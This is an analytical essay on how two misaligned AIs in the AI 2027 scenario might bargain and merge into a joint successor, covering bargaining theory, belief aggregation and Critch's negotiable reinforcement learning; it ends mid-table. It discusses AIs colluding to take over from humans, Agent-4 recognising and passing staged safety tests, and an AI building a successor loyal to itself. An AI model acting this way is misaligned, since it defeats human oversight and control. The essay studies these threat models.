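Changing the scale on which one AI's utility is measured can reverse which outcome a weighted sum favors. So if two AIs agree to merge "with weights 0.6 and 0.4" but don't agree on how to measure utility, they haven't settled what the merged AI will pursue.

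Linear goals also create a problem that no choice of units can solve. Say the thumbtack AI has a 40% chance of winning a war that would destroy nothing, so it can expect 40 tacks from fighting. A merged AI that weights paperclips at 0.6 and tacks at 0.4 would make no tacks, so the thumbtack AI would refuse to merge. Raising the weight on tacks makes no difference until it passes 0.5, and then the merged AI makes only tacks, so the paperclip AI refuses. At exactly 0.5, every split scores 50, so the merged AI has no reason to prefer one to another. If tacks then turned out to need slightly less energy, it would make only tacks.

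A graph with clips on one axis and tacks on the other shows why. Every way of using up the matter is *Pareto optimal*, meaning neither AI can do better without the other doing worse, and these points form a straight line. A weighted sum is always highest at one end of a straight line, unless it's tied along the whole length. If the AIs have square-root or logarithmic utilities and the axes show those utilities instead, the line bends outwards, and a weighted sum can be highest at a point in the middle.

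#### Putting both AIs on the same scale

A natural way to put both parents' utilities on a common scale is to set each parent's best possible outcome at 1 and its worst at 0 before applying the weights. Doubling the thumbtack AI's utilities then has no effect, because the rescaling cancels it. However, the result depends on which outcomes count as possible.

In the linear example, this rule still gives 100 clips and no tacks. If the AIs then discover that half of the matter can't be made into tacks, the thumbtack AI's best outcome falls to 50 tacks. Each tack now scores 0.4 divided by 50, or 0.008, and each clip scores 0.6 divided by 100, or 0.006. The merged AI therefore makes as many tacks as it can, which is 50, and turns the rest of the matter into clips. Learning that less matter can become tacks has raised the thumbtack AI's share from nothing to half. Two AIs could still adopt this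 rule, but they would first have to agree on which outcomes to count, and each would want a list that favours its own goals.

### When the resources differ

Linear goals don't always lead to a merged AI that serves only one parent. If some materials suit one parent's goals better than the other's, an AI that maximizes a weighted sum of the goals can end up serving both. Alexander's case for merging rather than dividing the universe rested partly on this possibility.

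Suppose there are 100 units of iron and 100 units of brass. A unit of iron makes three clips or one tack, and a unit of brass makes one clip or three tacks. If the AIs split both materials evenly and don't trade, the paperclip AI makes 150 clips from its 50 units of iron and 50 clips from its 50 units of brass, for a total of 200. The thumbtack AI likewise makes 200 tacks.

A merged AI would make clips from all of the iron and tacks from all of the brass, giving 300 of each. Let *w* be the weight on clips and 1 − *w* the weight on tacks. A unit of iron is worth 3*w* as clips and 1 − *w* as tacks, so the AI makes clips from it whenever *w* is above 0.25. A unit of brass is worth *w* as clips and 3(1 − *w*) as tacks, so the AI makes tacks from it whenever *w* is below 0.75. Any weight between 0.25 and 0.75 gives the same result, so the parents don't need to agree on an exact weight. Here too,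 a 60-40 weighting doesn't give a 60-40 mix, but both parents would welcome the result.

Outside that range, the merged AI makes only one product. At a clip weight of 0.8, it makes 400 clips and no tacks. The thumbtack AI would rather keep its half of the materials, even without trade.

The two AIs could do as well by trading as by merging, provided that trading used up no resources. The paperclip AI swaps its 50 units of brass for the thumbtack AI's 50 units of iron, and each makes 300 of its product. If the paperclip AI instead starts with 60% of both materials, it can make 240 clips and the thumbtack AI can make 160 tacks without trading. If it then trades 40 units of brass for the other's 40 units of iron, it makes 320 clips and the thumbtack AI makes 240 tacks. A merged AI could not make more of both products than that.

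### Ways to get a real mixture

If the two AIs have linear goals and every resource suits them equally well, a successor that maximizes a weighted sum of those goals will leave one of them with nothing. They can still compromise, but only by dropping one of the assumptions behind Harsanyi's theorem or by putting the compromise somewhere other than the successor's goals.

#### A lottery before the merger

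The simplest way is to draw lots. With 60% probability the new AI makes only paperclips, and with 40% probability it makes only thumbtacks. An AI with linear utility values this exactly as much as a guaranteed 60 or 40 units of matter, so neither parent has any reason to object. (One reply to AI 2027 proposes something similar, a lottery over which AI is deleted.)

Dai reached the same difficulty another way in a follow-up to his message about merging. He imagined an AI that scores 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another that scores the same way for staples. They can't both succeed, but they can both fail, for example by fighting a ruinous war or by taking half of the universe each. If they build a successor that maximises the sum of their scores, it will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if only slightly. If the AI with the other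 goal knows this beforehand, it will refuse to merge. Both would accept a roughly even chance of getting their way, but no AI that maximises expected utility can prefer a gamble to both of its possible outcomes. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be able to agree only on a successor that is irrational by the usual standard.

In the discussion under *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, one participant replied that this isn't necessary. The parents can agree on the odds, flip the coin themselves, and then build a perfectly rational successor with whichever goal won. Another participant accepted that this works but found it unsatisfying, because the parents do all the compromising and the successor doesn't share their joint preferences.

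Both are right, and for two AIs that only want a good deal, the objection hardly matters. But the lottery keeps one parent's goals and discards the other's instead of blending them. The loser still has to go through with the deal, so the AIs need a coin that neither can rig and a way to stop the loser from backing out.

#### Nash's product

Mathematicians who study bargaining usually begin with Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash set each party's utility at zero if they reach no deal, and argued that two rational bargainers should pick the outcome with the largest product of utilities. Rescaling doesn't affect the choice. If the thumbtack AI doubles its utilities, every product doubles, so the same outcome still has the largest product.

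Nash derived the product from conditions that a fair bargain should meet. The parties shouldn't settle for a deal if another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. And removing deals they rejected shouldn't change the deal they make. The proof rescales both utilities so that the outcome with the largest product gives each party exactly 1. No available outcome can then have a sum above 2, because mixing a small chance of it with the outcome that gives each party 1 would produce a larger product. The available outcomes therefore lie inside a symmetrical region, where the first two conditions select the point that gives each party 1. By the third condition, removing the extra outcomes that make the region symmetrical doesn't change the answer.

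Maximising the product of two parties' gains can lead to a different deal from maximising the sum. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter, and the product is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so Bill would keep it if they wanted the largest sum. Bill would then gain 14 and Jack 4, but the product would drop to 56. Jack's gain is smaller, so adding a point to it raises the product by more than adding a point to Bill's.

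Suppose the paperclip and thumbtack AIs both have linear utilities and would get nothing without a deal. The Nash product is then largest when they take 50 units each. Their relative strength affects the bargain by changing what each would get without a deal. If instead they would fight a war that destroys half of the matter, and the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 30 clips from fighting and its rival can expect 20 tacks. Nash's solution gives each of them the same gain over that, which makes 55 clips and 45 tacks. The split is 60-40 only if war destroys nothing, and it gets closer to even the more a war would destroy. So if Nash is right about rational bargainers, they wouldn't quite divide things "in proportion to their strength".

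Two AIs could also use Nash's solution to choose the weights in Harsanyi's theorem, because after the rescaling in Nash's proof, the best deal has the largest sum as well as the largest product. This works well when the line of possible outcomes is curved. When the line is straight, as it is for linear goals, the weights make every point on it equally good, so a successor that uses them doesn't care whether it makes 55 clips or none. It has no reason to keep to the split its parents chose unless they also write that split down.

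Nash's solution also gives a smaller share to an AI that dislikes risk, because such an AI will settle for less. If the thumbtack AI has square-root utility, its rival has linear utility, and neither gets anything without a deal, the thumbtack AI gets only about 33 units out of 100. Both AIs would therefore like to appear less cautious than they are, so the quality of a bargain depends on how well they can check each other's utility functions.

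#### Kalai and Smorodinsky's proportions

Not everyone accepts Nash's condition that removing options the parties wouldn't have chosen makes no difference to the outcome. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it and proved that their four axioms also lead to a single solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained from any deal.

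If all 100 units can become either product, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule again gives 50 each. But suppose only half of the matter can be made into tacks. Nash's solution is still 50 each, because the deals that disappeared wouldn't have been chosen. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives the paperclip AI about 67 and the thumbtack AI about 33, because the paperclip AI could have hoped for 100 and the thumbtack AI for only 50. It seems natural in a negotiation for the side with better prospects to get a better deal, but this makes the bargain depend on outcomes that neither side expects. Like Nash's solution, the bargain doesn't change if one AI rescales its utilities, and a successor that maximises a weighted sum of linear utilities can't be relied on to carry it out.

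Two AIs choosing among several fair-looking rules would also have to bargain over which rule to use. In this example, the paperclip AI would argue for Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, and the thumbtack AI for Nash's.

#### Geometric rationality

The methods so far treat bargaining as something the parents do once. Their successor could also keep bargaining on their behalf by maximising a product in every decision. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, has defended something close to this. Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality* (2022) is named after a group of techniques, including Nash bargaining, that maximise a geometric average, which multiplies numbers together where an ordinary average adds them.

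With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the successor would maximise (expected clips)^0.6 × (expected tacks)^0.4. Even if each parent's utility is linear in its own product, the successor splits 100 units into 60 clips and 40 tacks. Doubling the thumbtack AI's utilities multiplies every score by about 1.32, so the successor's choices stay the same. This gives Alexander's 60-40 mix a clear meaning.

The drawback is that the successor no longer maximises expected utility. Making only clips or only tacks would score zero, but a coin flip between the two gives an expected 50 clips and 50 tacks, and scores 50. The successor therefore prefers the coin flip to either of its outcomes, which violates the independence axiom. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* attributes this to the multiplication, which can make a mixture score much higher than either of its parts.

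Garrabrant accepts this consequence and illustrates it with a married couple, Alice and Bob. Alice wants to live in Atlanta, and Bob wants more strongly to live in Boston, so they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, which would suit him extremely well and Alice only about as well as Boston. They agree to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get the job, because Bob would do so well in California. Their choice between Atlanta and Boston therefore depends on the chance of moving to California, even if they never move there.

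Such a couple might seem open to exploitation. Once the job falls through, a stranger could offer to let them go to Boston for a penny, and they would seem to want to pay. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse because they are following the plan they made beforehand, and Bob's bad luck doesn't make that plan unfair. A critic suggested that Bob could take Boston and compensate Alice, which would leave both better off than a rule like this. Garrabrant answered that he was assuming compensation was impossible, or at least inefficient. Two AIs dividing up matter can usually compensate each other easily, so the case for geometric rationality is strongest when their goals are all-or-nothing, like those in Dai's example.

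A geometrically rational successor would also have to stick to plans it made before it knew how they would turn out. Suppose it flips a coin and the result is "only paperclips". If it forgot about the coin and started afresh, paperclips alone would score zero and it would flip again.

### What the two AIs could have agreed on

AI 2027 describes Consensus-1 as a genuine compromise between two misaligned AIs. If each AI values its own product linearly and both can use the same matter equally well, no successor can meet three conditions at once: maximising expected utility, never turning down something both parents want, and reliably making both products.

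The parents could drop the condition that their successor never turns down what they both want. They might then build one that maximises expected utility but scores clips and tacks logarithmically, although neither parent does. It would always split its matter 60-40. Suppose it could gamble its 100 units on a coin flip that leaves it with either 200 or 40. Both parents would accept, because the average is 120. The successor would refuse, because on a logarithmic scale losing 60% hurts more than doubling helps. Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that some gamble like this exists, but it may never come up, and two AIs might accept a little excess caution in return for a dependable split.

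AI 2027 doesn't give enough detail to tell whether Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 face this problem. An AI that wants power and knowledge without limit may value every galaxy about equally. If Agent-5 is like this and DeepCent-2 wants the same for its own collective, a weighted sum of their goals would probably give almost everything to one of them. Agent-5's patience doesn't settle the matter, because patience would make sense both for an AI that wants every galaxy and for one that would soon be satisfied.

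AI 2027 gives one hint of specialisation, since it allows that the Earth may be special to Agent-4. If the Earth is not special to DeepCent-2, the situation is like the iron and brass example. Consensus-1 could run the planet to suit Agent-4 and compensate DeepCent-2 with asteroids and other stars. Both AIs could have linear goals and still want to merge for a wide range of weights.

AI 2027's description of 2035 also narrows down what the compromise could have been. A footnote gives DeepCent-2, Agent-4's Chinese counterpart, a place in the utopia, so both AIs evidently got something. That seems to rule out a lottery that DeepCent-2 lost, and a weighted sum of their goals that was maximized by satisfying only Agent-5's. The two AIs might have had goals with diminishing returns, or found different parts of the universe more useful, or divided the universe between them and built Consensus-1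 to enforce the division.

The last of these is by far the easiest to define. An agreement to give one AI 55% of the matter and the other 45% doesn't require comparing their utilities, and it means the same thing whatever units those utilities are in. But it's a treaty, and the AI that enforces it needn't share either parent's goals.

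## What if the two AIs disagree about the facts?

Harsanyi's theorem, which makes a merged AI's utility a weighted sum of its parents' utilities, assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the same events. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 might not, since they were trained differently and one is much more capable than the other. They could easily disagree about what lies in distant space or whether an untried technology will work. If they do, a successor with one set of beliefs and one fixed weighted sum of goals will sometimes turn down things that both parents want.

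### Agreeing for opposite reasons

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Each man scores winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0, and dying at −5. With these scores, a man should fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%. Each is at least 85% sure he will win. At 85%, the duel has an expected score of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, slightly better than the 0 for calling it off.

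So both prefer the duel, although they want opposite results and can't both be right about the odds. Suppose an arbitrator adds up their utilities with equal weights. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −5, so the total is −4 whoever wins, and the arbitrator will call off the duel whatever he believes about their marksmanship. But Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities depended on respecting unanimous preferences, which here would mean letting the duel go ahead.

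### Two impossibility results

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, the economists Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) showed that this conflict is general. They looked for a procedure that would form a group's beliefs from its members' beliefs alone and its values from their values alone, and then have the group maximise expected utility. They required the group to hold any belief that all its members shared, and its decisions to be Pareto optimal. They proved that the only procedures meeting these conditions are dictatorial, meaning that the group adopts one member's beliefs.

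Suppose a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI both have linear goals but disagree about whether a distant star has planets. The paperclip AI gives this a probability of 0.9 and the thumbtack AI gives it 0.1. The paperclip AI is then indifferent between one extra clip if there are planets and nine extra clips if there are none, because 0.9 × 1 equals 0.1 × 9. The thumbtack AI doesn't care about clips, so a successor that respects unanimity must be indifferent too. If the successor values clips, it must therefore think planets are nine times as likely as no planets. By the same argument, if it values tacks, it must think planets are one-ninth as likely as no planets. It can't think both, so it has to stop caring about one of the two products.

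Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved a similar result for a single, fixed set of preferences instead of a general procedure, which is closer to the position of two AIs that merge only once. If the group has to follow its members only when they all strictly prefer something, one member must dictate. If it must also side with a member who has a preference when the others are indifferent, there is no solution, because a dictator ignores everyone else even when he is indifferent himself. These results do not cover some special cases in which one party's beliefs or goals are a mixture of the others', and a compromise may exist in those cases.

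### Counting unanimity only where beliefs agree

One response is to weaken the unanimity condition. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997, published in 2015), Mongin argued that a group needn't follow its members' shared preference if they hold it for conflicting reasons. He called such agreement "spurious unanimity". Each member may be rational and have a good reason, but together the reasons don't give the group a case it can accept.

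Gilboa and his co-authors turned this into a theorem. They applied the unanimity condition only to choices between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have probabilities everyone agrees on. The duel isn't a lottery in this sense, so the condition doesn't require the group to favour it just because both men do. If the group maximises expected utility, its preferences meet this restricted condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities.

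Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities also determines what the group believes when its members disagree. The proof begins with an event that all the members consider 50% likely. They are indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group must then be indifferent too, so it must also consider the event 50% likely. This and some geometry imply that the group's probability for any event is a weighted sum of its members' probabilities. The weights on beliefs add up to 1 but needn't match the weights on goals, so two merging AIs would have to negotiate both sets of weights.

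The merged AI that Dai proposed in 2008 already had this form, with one linear combination of its parents' probabilities and another of their utilities. It would satisfy the restricted condition but refuse some deals that both parents preferred.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises an objection even to the restricted condition. The parties may agree on probabilities only because they haven't shared their information. Suppose a fault has occurred in one of three factories. One AI has ruled out the third factory, and the other has ruled out the second. Each gives the first factory a probability of 50%, so they appear to agree. If they shared what they know, both would be certain that the fault is in the first factory. This is less of a problem for a merger than for a society, because Dai's AIs hand over all their information along with their assets. But they would need to share the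 information before settling the terms, and a rival may not want to.

A society has good reason to be wary of bets. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) point out in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that when people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may well be mistaken, which needn't be so when they trade because their tastes differ. The paper therefore counts a trade as an improvement only if some shared belief could make it attractive to everyone. No such belief exists for the duel, since the two men can't both have a chance above 83%.

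Two AIs building their own replacement have less reason to care about this, because they aren't asking an impartial observer what would be good for both of them. If each prefers a bet by its own estimate of the odds, each will prefer a successor that honours the bet.

### Critch's shifting weights

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what such a successor would do. He considered two nations, "allies or adversaries", that might build one powerful AI together instead of racing to build two. Each party has its own utility function and its own beliefs about how the world works and what the AI will observe. Before switching the AI on, they agree on its *policy*, a complete rule for what to do after any sequence of observations. They want the policy to be Pareto optimal, with each party judging it by its own beliefs.

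Critch proved that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, at every step, it chooses the action with the highest value of

*w*₁ × P₁ × E₁ + *w*₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights the parties start with. P₁ is the probability, under the first party's beliefs, of everything the machine has observed so far, given what the machine did. E₁ is the utility the first party would expect from the action under those beliefs. P₂ and E₂ are defined the same way for the second party. The machine therefore judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and over time gives more weight to the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observed.

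The proof relies on an imaginary coin. Before the machine starts, a Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the value each party expects from it. The sum is the same as if a coin, biased according to the weights, had put the machine in one of two worlds. In each world, a different party is right about the facts and only its goals count. The machine can't see how the coin landed, but it updates on what it observes by the ordinary rules of probability. As one party's predictions succeed, the machine becomes more confident that it is in that party's world and gives that party's goals more weight. If the parties have the same beliefs, they predict everything equally well, so the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

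This gets around the impossibility results because the successor's goals now depend on which parent was right as well as on the parents' goals. Critch admits that this mixes up "is" and "ought", since the machine acts as if evidence about the world were evidence about what is worth wanting. He suggests that a person who behaved this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

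#### A bet about planets

Suppose the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI start with equal weights and build a telescope to look at the distant star. The paperclip AI had put the probability that the star has planets at 0.9, and the thumbtack AI had put it at 0.1. If the telescope finds planets, the paperclip AI's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the thumbtack AI's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Only the ratio matters, so these can be rescaled to 0.9 and 0.1. If the telescope finds no planets, the weights become 0.1 and 0.9.

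With logarithmic utilities, the successor divides its matter in proportion to the weights, as in the earlier examples. Out of 100 units, it makes 90 clips and 10 tacks if there are planets, and the reverse if there are none. Beforehand, each AI thinks it has a 90% chance of getting 90 units and a 10% chance of getting 10. To an AI with logarithmic utility, this is as good as getting about 72 units for certain, whereas fixed weights would give it only 50. With linear utilities, the gap is larger because the winner takes everything, so each AI expects 90 units on average.

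Both AIs accept because each judges the deal by its own odds. Each expects to gain, though there are still only 100 units to share. Once the telescope finds planets, the thumbtack AI knows it will get 10 units instead of 50. Its goals haven't changed, and the bet was reasonable given what it believed, but it would now prefer equal weights. Whether it could restore them depends on how firmly the deal binds the successor.

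If Dai's successor weighted its parents' beliefs equally, it would give planets a probability of 0.5. After finding them, it would trust the paperclip AI's other opinions about the universe nine times as much as the thumbtack AI's, as updating an average of two sets of beliefs requires. But it would still weight their goals equally and make 50 of each product. In both versions, a parent that predicts badly loses influence over the successor's beliefs, but only in Critch's does it also lose influence over the successor's goals.

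The star didn't matter to either AI until they disagreed about it. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares this to a $100 bet about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer may be useless to both people, but whoever is holding the money needs it to know whom to pay.

Disagreements don't always change what the successor does, however. In Critch's main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split. A robot that gives their goals fixed weights can't match this for both of them, because it either halves the cake whatever its colour or favours one person too heavily.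 But if they were each only 60% sure, they would expect only 18 from the bet and would rather split the cake. The weights would still shift to 0.6 for whoever was right and 0.4 for the other, but the robot would keep halving the cake.

### The frozen lake experiment

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes a small agent of this kind that settled a bet between its two principals, the parties it acts for. The test used FrozenLake, a simple environment in which an agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid to reach a goal, modified to have a different kind of goal for each principal. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that a move fails with probability 0.2 and the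 agent lands on a neighbouring square it didn't choose. The researchers computed a policy using 331 sample points, each representing a possible level of confidence in the two principals' views.

On a lake that wasn't slippery, the agent first set off towards goal 2. But each successful move was slightly better evidence for principal 1, who had predicted it with certainty, than for principal 2, who had given it a probability of 0.8. After eight moves without a slip, principal 2's weight relative to principal 1's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about a sixth, of its starting value. At the ninth frame, the agent turned towards goal 1. On a slippery lake, the same agent's first move happened to fail. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

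Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal expected along the way, since a party that expects little from the agent may be tempted to stop cooperating. From each point on the two paths, they ran 100 simulations that assumed the losing principal's beliefs were true. On the lake that wasn't slippery, principal 2 expected a good result until the ninth frame, when its expectations fell sharply. On the slippery lake, principal 1 knew immediately that it had lost.

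The experiment shows that the mathematics works as intended in a toy world with beliefs chosen by hand, but not that real parties would accept such a deal or stick to it. Principal 1's fate does illustrate a real danger of signing one. An AI that is completely certain of something and turns out to be wrong loses its whole share, and no later success can restore it.

### A stronger and a weaker parent

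Even modest differences in forecasting skill add up under this rule. Suppose that on twenty separate occasions, Agent-5 gives a probability of 0.6 to what actually happens and DeepCent-2 gives it 0.5. If their goals started with equal weights, Agent-5's would now have a weight of about 0.97 and DeepCent-2's about 0.03. So if Consensus-1 followed Critch's rule and the two AIs disagreed about many things, it could start as a compromise and end up serving almost only the better forecaster. That would probably be Agent-5, the more capable of the two.

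DeepCent-2 should anticipate this. If it knows that Agent-5 is usually right when they disagree, it should move its estimates towards Agent-5's, which leaves less to bet on. Critch's theorem assumes that the parties have already taken each other's beliefs into account and still disagree. He lists the stage before this as an unsolved problem, and suggests that a party might give up some of its weight in exchange for what the other knows.

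But DeepCent-2 can't safely defer to a rival that may be lying. Agent-5 could report false probabilities to talk DeepCent-2 out of a good bet or into a bad one. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems his method leaves open. A cautious weaker AI might therefore insist on fixed weights, or a fixed division of resources, and give up the gains betting seems to offer.

### Would two superintelligences disagree at all?

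One famous argument is that they wouldn't. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they have the same *prior* (the probabilities they would assign before getting any evidence of their own) and their current probabilities for the event are *common knowledge*. This means that both people know these probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

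An opinion is evidence. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib, explain that knowing someone's opinion gives you a powerful summary of everything that person knows. When the paperclip AI hears that the thumbtack AI puts the probability of planets at 0.1, it should ask what a competent reasoner must have seen to be so doubtful. It then lowers its own estimate, the thumbtack AI learns from the size of that change, and they continue until they agree.

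Two superintelligences could follow this reasoning much better than people can, but rivals may not meet the theorem's strict conditions. The AIs would have to know that they share a prior and that each draws the correct conclusions from its evidence. It isn't clear what the prior of a trained AI would be, because training supplies both its information and its habits of inference. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 had different training, so they might weigh the same evidence differently even after sharing all of it. And their probabilities can't become common knowledge while each suspects the other of misreporting its own. Inspecting each other's workings would help with the suspicion, but not with a difference in priors.

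The two AIs would probably still agree on most things, since a large amount of shared evidence tends to bring beliefs together even when the priors differ. They are most likely to keep disagreeing where evidence is scarce, for example about how common alien civilisations are or what physics allows at energies nobody has reached. The answers could also affect how much distant galaxies are worth. The AIs could delay their merger to investigate the questions that are easier to answer. For the rest, they would have to choose between a successor that gives more weight to the goals of whichever AI turns out to be right and one that keeps the weights fixed.

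## Do AIs have goals that can be extracted and combined?

A successor can add, multiply or reweight two utility functions only if somebody can supply them, and neural networks don't come with one. A network is a long list of numbers that training adjusts until the network does well at its tasks. Whatever goals it has are spread through those numbers in a form nobody chose.

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a question posted on LessWrong in 2023, calls it increasingly plausible that AIs won't have explicit utility functions, in which case telling them to merge those functions is no more useful than telling humans to merge theirs. The questioner adds that reading each other's source code wouldn't help much either, because for neural networks that is like two people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. An AI could run a copy of its rival to see what it does, but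 it would have as much trouble containing it safely as people would. Some writers expect AIs to share aims because they learn in similar ways, but the questioner replies that this is even more true of humans, who still fight.

Wei Dai gave two replies. First, he argued that an AI that keeps improving itself will probably end up with a utility function, or some other stable and explicit statement of its values, even if it didn't start with one, because explicit values are harder for others to manipulate, less likely to drift, and make coordination easier. Second, AIs can merge without utility functions by negotiating and jointly building a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs. He suggested that the nearest human equivalent may be having and raising children together, and expected the AI version to take far fewer resources and work better. He thought AIs with simple values,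 such as paperclip maximisers, would have an advantage either way, which he considered bad news.

Dai's first reply fits the American side of AI 2027 quite well. Agent-4 starts as a "sprawling collection of conflicting heuristics" and builds Agent-5, which has one short goal and runs largely on readable code. But Agent-4 keeps that goal simple by leaving its own values out of it. The story therefore illustrates how an AI might come to have an explicit goal, but not how an AI might make its existing values explicit. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't mention a similar change on the Chinese side, so DeepCent-2 may still have a mix of conflicting heuristics when the two AIs start to negotiate.

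The second reply is that an AI that can't write down what it wants can still judge whether it likes what a draft successor does, just as people can choose a house without being able to define a good one. But the AI can only judge the behaviour it sees. In AI 2027, OpenBrain tests Agent-4 with staged temptations that are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves. Two AIs testing a prototype successor could be fooled in the same way, unless they understood how it worked inside.

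A commenter in the same thread suggested a more direct method, in which the merged program has both networks score a situation and then adds the scores. This could combine values even if they are stored in big matrices. Dai had made a similar suggestion in 2019, but added that the AIs would probably have to look inside the networks to decide how much weight to give each score. That qualification is needed because a network that scores on a larger scale counts for more in the sum. Another problem is that a network's judgements are most reliable on situations like those it trained on. A successor that searches billions of possible futures for the highest total will tend to find ones that a network has misjudged.

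Kokotajlo also answered, two years before he published AI 2027, and argued that AIs may not need to coordinate much to take over. He pointed out that the conquistadors conquered various places while fighting each other. He asked the questioner to imagine billions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann running on servers around the world and deciding that it would be better if they were in charge. The questioner doubted that the copies would decide anything together, since cooperating even with a near-copy of yourself isn't trivial, and expected most of them to end up working for one group of humans or another. But the questioner agreed that humans could lose control to AIs that coordinate badly. If Kokotajlo is right, people have reason to worry whether or not AIs can merge, but his argument isn't evidence that they can. The conquistadors are a precedent for a version of 2029 in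 which Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 keep fighting each other for control of the planet after humans have lost it.

### Copying goals and pointing at their owner

A designer can give a successor its parent's goals in two ways. It can copy the content of the goals, so that the successor itself cares about paperclips, knowledge, or whatever else the parent cares about. Or it can make the successor try to bring about whatever the parent wants. Agent-4 used the second method when it built Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4.

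Pointing avoids much of the objection in the LessWrong thread, because Agent-4 only has to make its successor identify Agent-4 correctly and care about what happens to it. Agent-4 doesn't have to find its values among its circuits, decide which of them are real, or turn them into a utility function. With the same approach, neither parent would have to understand its rival's values, which could be very strange.

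Agent-5's goal still depends on words keeping their meaning. AI 2027 describes how Agent-3 thinks of itself as honest while further training changes what it counts as honesty, until a convenient turn of phrase no longer seems to it like a lie. Agent-5's goal relies on Agent-4 being able to "grow" and "flourish" in the ways it wants, and the meanings of those words could shift just as easily.

If Consensus-1's goal is to serve both of its parents, that goal is enough to guide it for a while, because both parents want their enemies gone and both can use more energy, factories and robots. Everything Consensus-1 does up to the end of 2030 would make sense even if it had no idea how to settle a disagreement between them.

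Suppose Consensus-1 is told to "serve both" parents, with a pointer to their goals instead of a description of them. When it reaches a galaxy that could hold either more of Agent-4's laboratories or more of whatever DeepCent-2 wants, that instruction doesn't determine which to choose. Consensus-1 needs weights and a common scale, and to set them it has to find out how much each parent wants things, which is the information that pointing was meant to make unnecessary. The parents have only postponed the work of extracting their goals. That may be sensible, since Consensus-1 will be better than they are at working out what a tangled mind wants, but they would be agreeing to a formula without knowing its result.

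If a successor's goal is defined by pointing at a parent that still exists, that parent also has a reason to change its own values. Suppose a successor has 100 units of matter, puts each parent's utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and maximises the sum. Each parent's utility is proportional to the square root of the amount of its own product, so each gets 50 units. The thumbtack AI then rewrites itself to care only about whether there are at least 99 tacks. If the successor makes 99 tacks and one clip, the tacks score 1 and the clip scores 0.1, for a total of 1.1. If it makes fewer than 99 tacks, the tacks score 0 and the total can't exceed 1, so it makes 99. The thumbtack AI has nearly doubled its share by adopting a more demanding goal, which is a gain by its old values.

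The parents could prevent this by pointing the successor at themselves as they were on the day of the deal. But Agent-4 was still undecided on that day, so Consensus-1 might have to run a sealed copy of it and let it think. Or they could fall back on a treaty that gives each parent a fixed share of the matter, so that neither gains by changing its tastes. (*AI 2027 Response*, a reader's reply to the scenario, has reservations of another kind, about whether the two AIs could enforce and carry out their collaboration.)

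### Must a capable agent act as if it had one utility function?

Some writers on AI safety make a stronger claim than Dai's, that any capable agent must behave as if it had a utility function. Otherwise, they argue, it will follow a *dominated* strategy, meaning one that is worse by the agent's own standards than another available to it. For example, an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with and less money.

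Going round in circles like this is clearly a mistake, so the dispute is mostly about agents whose preferences have gaps. Someone may have no preference between two careers, and still have none when one of them offers slightly more pay. A person who was indifferent between them would take the one with more pay. Philosophers call preferences with such gaps *incomplete*. A successor that contained both parents, each with a veto, would have incomplete preferences, because it would move from one option to another only when both parents approved.

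Wentworth once argued that such a committee is perfectly stable, but he later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) explains why with an example about pizza. John and David start with a cheese pizza and receive a series of offers to swap it for another. They accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping.

| Topping | Utility to John | Utility to David |
|---|---|---|
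| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
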